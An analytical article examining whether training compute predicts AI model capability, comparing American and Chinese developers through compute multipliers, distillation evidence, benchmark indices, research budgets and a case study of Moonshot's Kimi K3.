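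Fifteen days is too short for pre-training, but fine-tuning on a few billion tokens takes much less time, and the reply doesn't cover older Claude models. But Anthropic says Moonshot sent most of its requests to Opus models, and the attempt on Fable it describes was by another company, Zhipu, so the public evidence for the specific claim about Fable is weak. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 identifies itself as Claude in a significant share of answers. This suggests that the training data included text from Claude, but it doesn't show how the text got there or how much it improved the model.

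The number of exchanges does not show the effect either. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, assuming 10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each. That is 25 times what DeepSeek used to distill R1. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. At the same length per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to only 1.5 billion tokens. In some of them, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers, which would have supplied scores for reinforcement learning instead of text to copy. Anthropic says it found significant gains in its own research from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures that could be converted into a compute multiplier.

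The MIT study's data end in March 2025, so none of these 2026 counts can explain its developer effects. Evidence that a rival's model accounts for part of DeepSeek-V3's residual would have to come from an earlier period.

### Following the frontier and leading it

A residual that comes from a rival's model depends on the rival having trained that model first. It shows that the developer can get near the frontier with little compute once someone else has reached it. That ability is valuable to a company that sells inexpensive models, but the residual is poor evidence that the company would do as well with nobody ahead of it. The teacher's owner can also withhold its best models or reserve them for selected customers, which would reduce the follower's apparent efficiency.

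To test what a student would achieve without a teacher, DeepSeek trained the same Qwen 32B model by reinforcement learning alone for over 10,000 steps. The model reached 47% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version. A developer with only a small model and a modest budget clearly does better to distill from a stronger model. But the teacher in that experiment was DeepSeek's own R1, which it had trained with large-scale reinforcement learning.

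As Epoch AI reports, Lambert argues that a model usually can't learn to reason well across many kinds of task from a teacher's outputs alone, and has to learn from its own trial and error. A follower must therefore build what the leaders also need, including practice environments, software that checks answers and systems that run both at scale. This makes distillation weaker evidence that a developer is unable to lead. Of two companies that trained on Claude's outputs, one may be far more able to continue developing models without Claude.

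Leading developers may also train on the outputs of followers' models. Epoch AI mentions analyses of characteristic word choices suggesting that DeepSeek moved from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. It has also heard suggestions that Anthropic used data from DeepSeek's models, and is unsure how much weight any of this deserves. If leaders do learn from followers, training on another developer's outputs does not by itself distinguish followers from leaders.

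Tasks on which a developer's model beats every teacher available when it was trained would provide more informative evidence. Phi-4's lead over GPT-4o on GPQA is a small example, limited to exam questions. Anthropic's defences against distillation, which include showing summaries in place of Claude's full reasoning, may provide another test. If they work, developers that depended on Claude should move closer to the regression line with their next models, while developers with strong reinforcement learning of their own should stay where they are.

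## Does the US-China compute gap predict the capability gap?

OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek followed with R1 four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much training compute as OpenAI's o1. If compute predicts capability, R1 should have been clearly worse than o1, and a fitted slope gives a rough estimate of how much worse.

Suppose a leader trains with R times the compute of a follower. With a slope of b points per tenfold compute, the leader should be ahead by

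predicted lead = b × log₁₀(R)

If the leader is actually ahead by G points, then 10^(G / b) is the compute ratio that would normally produce such a lead. Dividing the real ratio by this one gives the follower's compute multiplier:

M = R / 10^(G / b)

A multiplier of 1 means that compute predicted the gap exactly. Above 1, the follower did better than its compute suggests.

A shallower slope raises the multiplier of a single model that beats its prediction, but in this comparison it usually lowers the follower's multiplier. If a leader with ten times the compute is 6 points ahead, the follower's multiplier is 3.2 at a slope of 12 and 1.4 at a slope of 7, because a 6-point lead corresponds to a larger difference in compute when the slope is shallower.

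### DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1

Epoch AI estimates that training took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The o1 figure is speculative and assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added relatively little compute. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, o1 should have led R1 by 12 points on GPQA Diamond. The same calculation in log-odds gives 13 points.

Epoch AI measured o1-preview, the early version of o1 from September 2024, at 70%, and DeepSeek reported 71.5% for R1. On these scores, o1-preview had no lead over R1, but the scores come from different test procedures, and the o1-preview score has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The finished o1 may also have been better than its preview. The table therefore shows the multiplier for a range of possible leads, first with the assumed compute for o1 and then with half of it.

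| o1's lead over R1 on GPQA Diamond | R1's multiplier if o1 used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | R1's multiplier if o1 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 points (o1-preview) | 13x | 6.7x |
| 0 points | 10x | 5.0x |
| 4 points | 4.6x | 2.3x |
| 8 points | 2.2x | 1.1x |
| 12 points | 1.0x | 0.5x |

Halving the estimate of o1's compute would halve the multiplier, and nobody outside OpenAI can rule out an error of that size. A 4-point lead for the finished o1 would halve it again. So R1 probably did better than its compute predicted, but the multiplier could be anywhere from about 2 to 13.

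Two models without reasoning training allow a cleaner comparison, because Epoch AI ran both tests itself and both compute figures come from published details. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 51% with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and DeepSeek-V2 scored 42% with 1.0 × 10²⁴. The compute ratio of 37 predicts a 19-point lead for Meta, but the actual lead was 9 points, which gives DeepSeek a multiplier of 6.6.

The slope is less trustworthy for R1 and o1 because it comes mostly from models without reasoning training. GPT-4o scored 49% in Epoch AI's tests, 21 points below o1-preview. A 21-point gain would take 56 times the compute on the fitted line, yet Epoch AI assumes OpenAI's training compute hardly rose. Reasoning training would cancel out of the comparison if it added the same 21 points to both companies' models, but an extra 5 points for DeepSeek would by itself produce a multiplier of 2.6.

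### Five pairs on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) partly avoids the problem of mixed test procedures. Epoch AI lists ECI scores and compute estimates for several American and Chinese reasoning models released within six weeks of each other. The next table shows the test for five pairs, using two of the earlier slopes, 12 and 7 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute.

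| American and Chinese model | Compute ratio | Predicted lead at slope 12 | Observed lead | Multiplier at slope 12 | Multiplier at slope 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 | 8.3x | 11.0 | 2.3 | 5.3x | 3.9x |
| Grok 3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 88x | 23.3 | −0.6 | 98x | 106x |
| GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 14x | 13.7 | 4.7 | 5.5x | 2.9x |
| Grok 4 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 104x | 24.2 | 2.2 | 69x | 51x |
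| gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 1.0x | 0.1 | −5.6 | 3.0x | 6.5x |

Every multiplier is above 1, but its size depends far more on the American model in the pair than on the Chinese one. R1 looks about 5 times as efficient as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but about 100 times as efficient as Grok 3. Epoch AI considers Grok 3 and Grok 4 probably inefficient for their size, so the two largest multipliers are mainly evidence about xAI.

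The two models in the last row used about the same amount of compute. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 5.6 points lower than Alibaba's model, though their confidence intervals overlap slightly. A company may not put its best methods into a model that competitors can download, so this comparison is weak evidence of what OpenAI can do with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

These are also some of China's best models, and a national average would look worse. In the GPQA data, GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 6 points below DeepSeek-V2 with an estimated 12 times the compute, which makes DeepSeek about 37 times as efficient as Zhipu. The estimate for GLM-4 is rough, but the difference is larger than most of those in the table. This is consistent with the MIT regression, which found no clear division by country.

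### A gap of seven months

Every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models have reached the same level an average of seven months later, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. Anthropic, which campaigns for export controls, says the United States has a substantial lead in compute but Chinese models are "not far behind".

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put American compute capacity at roughly ten times China's, a ratio we can use to predict the capability gap in ECI points. The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, so the observed gap of seven months is about 8 points.

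| Slope (ECI points per tenfold compute) | Lag predicted from a tenfold gap | China's multiplier for a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 months | 0.7x |
| 12 | 10 months | 2.1x |
| 15 | 13 months | 2.9x |

The national-level test is inconclusive. Compute predicts too large a gap at the two steeper slopes and slightly too small a gap at the shallowest, and all three slopes are consistent with Epoch AI's published results. The multipliers are also smaller than in the pairs above. R1 became famous because it was exceptional, while the average gap of seven months includes periods when Chinese developers had nothing comparable.

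Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a different conversion, in which a tenfold compute advantage is worth a lead of one to two years. On that basis, a seven-month lag despite a tenfold compute gap would imply that China uses its compute 2.6 to 5.1 times as efficiently as the US. Yet the essay finds no strong evidence of a Chinese efficiency advantage in DeepSeek or Moonshot's Kimi K2, and argues that most advances spread quickly between the two countries.

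The capability gap has recently narrowed in months, but perhaps not in ECI points. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 ECI points. At the earlier rate of progress, an 8-point gap equaled a seven-month lag. The same gap in points becomes a shorter lag when the frontier advances faster. The gap in points is the relevant measure for a regression on compute.

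Neither version counts unreleased models. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie argues in eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that the real gap may be widening, because American companies keep their strongest systems private while Chinese developers publish many of theirs. If he is right, the observed lag is shorter than the real one and China's multiplier is too high. Public benchmarks can't settle this, although some of the difference will show up when the American companies release those systems. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes how Moonshot's Kimi K3 has since restarted the argument about the size of the gap.

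### Chinese training compute since 2021

The compute ratio is at least as uncertain as the capability gap. Epoch AI compared the language models among the ten largest training runs at any given time, separately for China and the rest of the world. Since late 2021, training compute had grown 2.9-fold a year in China and 4.8-fold a year elsewhere. At their own growth rate, Chinese developers would have taken about two years to reach the level others had attained by January 2025, which implies a compute ratio of about 8 (2.9²).

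The growth rates depend somewhat on the method. Counting only the largest run at any time gives 3.1-fold in China and 4.2-fold elsewhere. Another way of fitting the Chinese trend gives 3.5-fold, which shortens the two years to one and a half and lowers the ratio to about 6.5. Epoch AI inferred the compute of 11 models in the data, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from their benchmark scores. Including these models barely changed the trends, but a test of whether compute predicts capability would have to leave them out.

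If both trends had continued, the ratio would have reached about 20 by October 2026. The models of 2025 partly support this. DeepSeek-V3.1 (August) used 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Kimi K2 Thinking (November) used 4.2 × 10²⁴ and Zhipu's GLM-4.6 (September) used 4.4 × 10²⁴, all less than the 7.8 × 10²⁴ for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max used more, with a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁵. The estimates for the US models GPT-5 and Grok 4 are 6.6 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁶, respectively.

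Chinese scores rose even though training compute grew little. Kimi K2 Thinking scores 8.5 ECI points above the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 but used only about 1.2 times the compute. At a slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, that much extra compute would add 1.1 points. Much of the rest probably came from reasoning training.

By April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the gap in training compute had grown, though not dramatically. It also guessed, with little confidence, that the gap in total compute had not changed much.

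Chinese chip production will not close that gap soon. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in September 2026 that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia this year, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. But Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad, and trade data are consistent with smugglers having brought more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. Estimates of Chinese compute that count only domestic production would therefore be far too low.

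### Where the two- to three-year prediction comes from

The largest claimed difference between prediction and observation comes from the technology newsletter Exponential View (2026), which wrote in May that Chinese laboratories, "suffocated by export controls", had developed an "efficiency moat". AgentWiki's *Chinese Training Compute (End 2025) vs US Training Compute (Mid-2023)* summarises the calculation behind this claim. At the end of 2025, Chinese laboratories had about as much training compute as American ones had in mid-2023, so scaling laws would predict a capability gap of two to three years, but the observed gap was six to eight months.

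Another summary, PulseAugur's *China's AI labs boost efficiency amid US chip export controls*, uses the two-to-three-year figure for the compute deficit. A laboratory with 2023's compute would be two to three years behind in capability only if it also had to use 2023's algorithms and data. Chinese researchers in 2025 could read everything published since 2023 and study the models released since then. Some of the difference between the predicted and observed gaps therefore comes from progress that American developers also benefited from.

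We can convert the time lag into a compute ratio and apply the regression slope. Mid-2023 to the end of 2025 is about two and a half years, and the ratio depends on how fast American compute grew in that time.

| Annual growth in American compute | Ratio after 2.5 years | Predicted capability lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 10x | 6–10 months |
| 4.8-fold | 50x | 10–18 months |

The ranges use slopes of 7 and 12 ECI points and progress of 14 points a year. The 4.8-fold growth is Epoch AI's rate for the largest training runs outside China. Growth of 2.5-fold would make the lag consistent with a tenfold ratio. The prediction in the upper row nearly matches the observed lag of six to eight months. The one in the lower row is longer than observed, but much shorter than two to three years.

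Another weak point is the division of chips between training and inference (running finished models for users). AgentWiki reports that the calculation accounts for this division in China. If the American figure covers all chips, the calculation compares Chinese training compute with American training and inference compute combined, which overstates China's deficit. AgentWiki is also a careless source, since it describes mid-2023 as eighteen months before the end of 2025, when the interval is thirty months. The newsletter may well be right about the direction of the gap, but a regression on compute would not predict a gap of two to three years.

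### Final runs, research budgets and national totals

A regression on training compute uses the compute of the final training run, which produces the released model. Most comparisons between countries use something broader, such as a company's research budget or all the AI chips in a country. The US-China compute ratio differs between these measures, so the predicted capability gap depends on which one is used.

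MiniMax and Zhipu disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, so Denain and Wu (2026) could compare two of these measures in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They estimated the cost of each company's final runs and divided it by the company's total spending on research compute. The last column multiplies their figures.

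| Company | Period | Research compute | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax on all research compute but only 15 times as much on final runs. At a slope of 12, those ratios predict gaps of 19 and 14 ECI points. The two ratios are closer for Zhipu, at 23 and 18. The companies' figures cover different periods, and comparing the same year would probably give larger ratios because OpenAI's spending was growing quickly.

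MiniMax's figures also include video models. Denain and Wu estimate that one of these, Hailuo 02, used about 40% of the compute in the company's final runs. That compute did not improve MiniMax's scores on language benchmarks. Without the Hailuo models, the share for final runs falls to 12.2%. Zhipu's research total is somewhat too low because it leaves out hardware the company owns. Dollars are also an imperfect measure of operations, because chips are idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

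Research compute does affect capability, because developers use it to test which data and algorithms are worth using in the final run. In a regression on final-run compute, the benefit appears as a higher residual, so a company with a huge research budget should look efficient. Chinese companies like MiniMax achieved their multipliers with few experiments of their own, which either makes those multipliers more impressive or suggests that the companies learned partly from other companies' experiments.

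In that case, followers should need fewer experiments and put a larger share of their budget into final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Zhipu doesn't. Denain and Wu think estimates for three companies, with wide error bars, are too little evidence either way.

The ratio of total compute spending is also large. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. But those two are not among China's richest technology companies, so the ratio is a poor guide to what a richer company like Alibaba can afford.

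National totals differ from both measures because many companies share them. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the United States has five times China's compute but a lead of only three to six months. The group points out that both countries divide their chips among many AI companies and other uses. If the United States has 100 units of compute and its largest developer holds 20, while China has 20 units and its largest developer holds 8, the national ratio is 5 but the ratio between the two developers is 2.5.

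China's compute may be less concentrated than that. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. On that estimate, OpenAI would have about four times as much compute as the largest Chinese developer if that developer held a quarter of the industry's total, and about ten times as much if it held a tenth. A country's total compute is more useful for predicting how widely it can use AI than how good its best model will be, and RAND uses the tenfold figure for the first purpose.

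### DeepSeek's methods and the copying of ideas

If Chinese developers do get more from their compute, scarcity may have helped. Brookings says Chinese laboratories focus on efficiency partly because they lack compute and capital. Epoch AI adds that a laboratory with small training runs can afford to try an unproven design, whereas a failed run at OpenAI's scale would be very expensive.

DeepSeek's best-known innovations are multi-head latent attention (MLA) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). MLA compresses what the model keeps in memory about earlier tokens, so long answers take less memory to generate. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates a group of answers to each question and the training procedure compares each answer with the group's average, so the developer does not need a second network to evaluate them.

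MLA and GRPO save little of the compute that a regression counts. MLA mainly reduces the memory needed to run the model, which the 6ND formula leaves out. GRPO applies only to reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI's estimates for DeepSeek-V3 and R1 differ by 0.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 15% of R1's total. If an older method had doubled that difference, R1 would have used 1.15 times as much compute. The methods may have contributed more indirectly, for example by making it practical to train on longer solutions, but their direct savings cannot explain a multiplier of 5.

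Laboratories with less compute do not obviously have an advantage in innovation. They have less compute for testing ideas, and some algorithms bring larger gains at larger scale. Epoch AI notes that transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. It grants that these inventions may not have required much compute, but finds it telling that they came from companies with plenty of it.

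Copying is a more plausible source of efficiency. After OpenAI announced o1, several laboratories built reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic needed about two weeks. A similar case in biology is better documented. Seven months after Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, academics had built a substitute called RoseTTAFold from high-level descriptions of the design. It used about half the compute but scored about 80 to AlphaFold 2's 90, so it was not clearly more efficient.

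Copying also works in both directions. American companies can read DeepSeek's papers and download its models, and any method they adopt from them raises American scores. Copying helps China in this test only if Chinese developers learn more from American ones than American developers learn from them. Even a developer that learned a rival's method instantly would be delayed, since a new training run may take three months. Copying also hasn't made research unnecessary for MiniMax and Zhipu, which both spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

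Epoch AI doubts that such spillovers could offset a tenfold difference in compute. It cites a study in which a 10% rise in research spending by technologically similar firms increased a firm's market value by 2–3%. This is weak evidence because market value is only loosely related to benchmark scores, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

### What pay and age say about talent

Epoch AI thinks that the companies with the most compute probably also have the best researchers, partly because they pay more. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic. At DeepSeek they earn 50,000 to 100,000 yuan a month, paid 14 times a year, or $100,000–200,000 annually. Epoch AI estimates that the American salaries are around twice the Chinese ones even after adjusting for purchasing power. That looks high, since the American salary is only 2.3 times the middle of DeepSeek's range before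 the adjustment, and lower Chinese prices should reduce that ratio considerably.

Two equally able researchers can earn very different salaries in San Francisco and Hangzhou. If a researcher of a given ability costs half as much in China, low pay is an advantage for DeepSeek. Where researchers choose to work is better evidence than salaries of who attracts the best. Epoch AI reports that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and that Chinese researchers, anecdotally, regard the United States as the most desirable place to work.

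Researchers who remain in China may still be very good. Interconnected (2026), in an account of visits to Chinese laboratories, describes researchers in their mid-20s, most of whom studied only in China. Many are doctoral students on one- or two-year internships, with the same access to data and compute as permanent staff. It contrasts this with the few internships available at leading Western companies.

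This shows that Chinese laboratories can build strong models with young, locally educated staff. It is unclear whether the staff explain the multiplier, because no comparable American laboratory has trained a model with the same compute, data and published methods but different people.

### Was DeepSeek simply on trend?

DeepSeek's reported cost of $5.6 million for a model at GPT-4's level led some people to argue that American chip controls had backfired. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) rejected that conclusion. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek was on the normal trend of falling costs, and that a new model should need much less compute than an old one of the same quality, whoever builds it. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but his argument can be judged on the numbers.

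The original GPT-4 from March 2023 is a convenient starting point, with an ECI of 125.8 and an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The slope converts each later model's extra ECI points into an equivalent multiple of compute. Multiplying this by any saving in actual compute gives the total efficiency gain over GPT-4, and annualizing that gain over the time between the releases gives a yearly rate of improvement.

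| Model | Compute relative to GPT-4 | ECI points above GPT-4 | Annual gain at slope 12 | Annual gain at slope 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 0.16x | 10.7 | 6.8x | 14x |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 0.19x | 13.6 | 9.9x | 27x |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1.6x | 15.9 | 3.8x | 12x |
| Grok 3 (February 2025) | 17x | 13.0 | 0.8x | 2.1x |

Whether DeepSeek was on trend depends on which estimate of the trend is used. At a slope of 12, both of its models fall within the range of published estimates, near the sixfold annual gain that Ho and colleagues found and the tenfold gain that Epoch AI considers most likely. Amodei's own guess was about fourfold a year, and by that standard DeepSeek-V3 was about 3 times better than expected and R1 about 5 times.

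An excess of 3 points is small given the uncertainty in the data. GPT-4's compute could plausibly be half or twice the estimate, and its ECI has a confidence interval of 12 points. But these errors affect all four rows in the same direction, so they cannot explain why DeepSeek's gains were larger than Anthropic's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is almost exactly on the fourfold trend.

Amodei's argument doesn't contradict the finding that compute overpredicts the gap, because DeepSeek can be on the trend for the whole field while the American companies that released models in the same months are below it. The argument does refute the comparison that alarmed investors, between DeepSeek's new model and an American one nearly two years older, because most of that difference would have appeared wherever the new model came from.

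It also reduces R1's advantage over o1. If OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, the underlying model dates from May 2024, about seven months before DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1. Over that time, a fourfold annual trend amounts to a factor of 2.3, and a tenfold trend to a factor of 4. If o1 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and led by 4 points, R1's multiplier was 2.3 before this adjustment, and the age difference explains all of it. If R1 matched an o1 that used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor between 2.5 and 4 remains.

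### Can efficiency offset a tenfold gap?

In April 2026 Epoch AI concluded that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot make up the whole difference through efficiency. It argued that followers can close the gap only through advantages the leaders don't share. New algorithms and copied ideas help both sides. Distillation favours the followers, but it seems to be worth less than a tenfold increase in compute.

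The tests above are mostly consistent with this. R1 and Qwen3 have multipliers of roughly 3 to 5 against the better American models, which would reduce a tenfold compute gap to between twofold and threefold. At a slope of 12, the leader would still be 4 to 6 ECI points ahead. The multipliers against xAI's models are much higher, but to lead, a Chinese company has to overtake the most efficient American developer as well as the least efficient.

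Epoch AI gives several reasons for doubt. It has little evidence on how much distillation saves across a broad range of skills, and it does not rule out another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models. It attributes the steady capability gap to a steady compute gap, but it relies on training compute because data on total budgets are scarce. In both countries, the models with the most compute are not always the best.

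The forecast also assumes that the tenfold compute gap persists. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. After that the gap becomes hard to predict, because China could produce more of its own chips or the controls could change. Even at a constant compute ratio, the American lead in capability could grow if companies with more compute use it to run more AI systems that speed up their research.

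## Kimi K3: one open-weight model on two capability indices

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and it released the weights for download later that month. Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026) reported that the largest Chinese models until then had 1.6 trillion parameters. K3 ranked third in the world on one widely used capability index. On a second index, an early estimate put it level with American models about five months older. The size of K3's residual therefore depends on which index the regression uses.

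### Estimating K3's training compute

Moonshot's model card lists 104 billion active parameters for Kimi K3. ArXivIQ's summary of the technical report gives 104.2 billion, compared with 32.6 billion for Kimi K2, the company's July 2025 model. Neither Moonshot's launch post nor two long summaries of the technical report give the number of training tokens, so the compute estimate has to be a range.

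*Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion training tokens for K2. This is a sensible lower estimate for K3 because developers seldom train a larger model on less data. Alibaba's 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 can serve as the upper estimate.

6 × (104.2 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) = 9.7 × 10²⁴

6 × (104.2 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) = 2.3 × 10²⁵

Both results cover pre-training only. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot also used reinforcement learning to train nine teacher models, for three kinds of task at three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled them into K3.

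### Third place or five months behind

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave K3 a score of 57 on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations. K3 ranked third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 59 and Claude Opus 4.8, just behind K3, at 56. The top three models were within three points of one another, so their order is less certain than K3's rank suggests.

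The blogger scaling01 applied the method of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to the first results for K3 and obtained 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. This is his own estimate, not an Epoch AI score. It places K3 between two American models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, and implies a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. When he measured the lag in the same way on the Artificial Analysis index, it was only 1.2 to 1.6 months.

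Much of the difference comes from what the two indices measure. According to scaling01, 58% of the Artificial Analysis index consists of short programming problems and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools. K3 does best on these kinds of tasks. On GDPval-AA, a test of office work scored like a chess rating, K3 reached 1668, compared with 1190 for its predecessor K2.6 and 1600 for Opus 4.8.

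The ECI sets its weights statistically. Epoch AI leaves out tests scored as ratings, such as WebDev Arena, because its method requires scores between 0 and 1. K3 took first place on WebDev Arena, where people vote on web pages built by competing models, but that result, one of its most impressive, cannot raise its ECI.

K3's mathematics results lower its ECI. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* cites an Epoch AI result of about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems written by mathematicians. The blogger notes that this is below the score of GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. K3 was also weak on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, scoring 23.4% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 32.3%.

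But the early ECI estimate also relies on an uneven mix of tests: FrontierMath, an older mathematics competition, science and factual questions, chess puzzles, and only two tests of agentic work. More programming results could well raise the estimate.

The gap between the two indices is also smaller than it looks from the ranks. Before the first Epoch AI results arrived, scaling01 fitted a formula that converts Artificial Analysis scores to ECI points. It converts a score of 57 to 158.3, with an 80% interval from 154.5 to 162.0. The direct estimate is 2.8 points lower, which is within that interval.

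### The spread across benchmarks

Moonshot published K3's scores on 35 benchmarks. scaling01 counts 12 on which K3 beat Fable 5 and 19 on which it beat GPT-5.6 Sol. The 35 include no cyber tests and no demanding test of pure mathematics. K3's position also varies a lot across them, as a few of the comparisons with Fable 5 show.

| Benchmark | What it tests | K3 | Fable 5 | K3's lead in log-odds |
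|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 91.2% | 88.0% | +0.35 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks on the command line | 88.3% | 84.6% | +0.32 |
| SWE Marathon | Long programming projects | 42.0% | 35.0% | +0.30 |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 67.5% | 70.0% | −0.12 |
| APEX-Agents | Professional office tasks | 37.6% | 43.3% | −0.24 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | 43.5% | 53.3% | −0.39 |

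Each model's training compute is the same in every row, so a difference in compute cannot explain why K3 leads in some rows and trails in others. At the MIT slope of 0.79, switching from Humanity's Last Exam to BrowseComp would multiply K3's apparent efficiency relative to Fable 5 by nearly nine. That slope comes from MMLU-Pro, and each of these tests must have its own slope, so the ninefold figure is only a rough guide to how much the choice of test matters.

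Some of the variation comes from how the models were tested. Moonshot ran K3 itself, often in its own software, and took several of Fable 5's scores from other organisations. On some tests, Fable 5 declines certain requests and the older Opus 4.8 answers in its place, which probably lowers Fable 5's score.

### K3's compute multiplier under each index

Fable 5, which has an ECI of 160, is the obvious comparison, but its training compute is unknown outside Anthropic. K3 scores about 4.5 points lower. Closing that gap would normally take 2.4 times the compute if ECI rises 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, or 4.4 times if it rises 7 points. K3 was therefore the more efficient of the two if Fable 5 used more than about 2.3 × 10²⁵ to 9.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, depending on these assumptions. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, a model from the previous summer, used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and it would be surprising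 if Fable 5 had used much less.

The table compares K3 with GPT-5, which has both numbers, although its compute estimate is speculative. Calculating a multiplier from the Artificial Analysis index also requires the slope of that index against training compute, which neither Epoch AI's fits nor the MIT regression provides. The last column instead uses scaling01's conversion to ECI points and assumes that it would give GPT-5 its actual ECI of 150. In each range, the first figure uses a slope of 12 and the second uses a slope of 7.

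| Assumed training tokens for K3 | K3's compute (FLOP) | Multiplier from the ECI estimate | Multiplier from the Artificial Analysis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 20x–42x | 34x–105x |
| 36 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 8x–18x | 14x–45x |

Switching from the ECI to the Artificial Analysis score raises K3's multiplier by a factor of 1.7 at the steeper slope and 2.5 at the shallower one. The unknown token count can change the multiplier by a similar factor, 2.3.

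All these multipliers are inflated because K3 came out 11 months after GPT-5. If the compute needed for a given result falls to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level each year across the field, ordinary progress accounts for a factor of 3.7 to 8.7. Dividing that out, at a slope of 12, gives K3 a multiplier of about 1 to 5 on the ECI and 2 to 9 on the Artificial Analysis score. K3 may therefore be an ordinary model for its compute and date according to the ECI, but that is hard to conclude from the Artificial Analysis score.

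Comparing K3 with its predecessor avoids relying on an American compute estimate. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning model that Moonshot built on K2, an ECI of 145.1. K3 scores 10.5 points higher. K3's pre-training took 3.2 times as much compute as K2's if the token counts were equal, and 7.4 times as much if K3 had 36 trillion tokens. After accounting for this extra compute, the efficiency gain is a factor of 1.0 to 2.3 at a slope of 12, and 4.2 to 9.8 at a slope of 7.

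Moonshot claims that changes to the architecture, data and training recipe made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2. This figure is a compute multiplier in the sense used here, and it falls between the two ranges. The models are a year apart, so the improvement would be slower than the fourfold annual gain that Dario Amodei guessed for the field, but the figure excludes any gains from better reinforcement learning.

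The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, reaches a similar view without a regression. He thinks K3 does better on benchmarks than in practical use, and that after correcting for this, its capability may be about what one would expect from a Kimi model with 2.8 trillion parameters. He adds that its unofficial ECI is exactly on the existing Chinese trend.

### Tests that developers cannot practise on

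K3's high Artificial Analysis score might reflect preparation for popular kinds of test. Private tests are only a partial check on this, because developers can still train models on similar tasks without seeing the questions.

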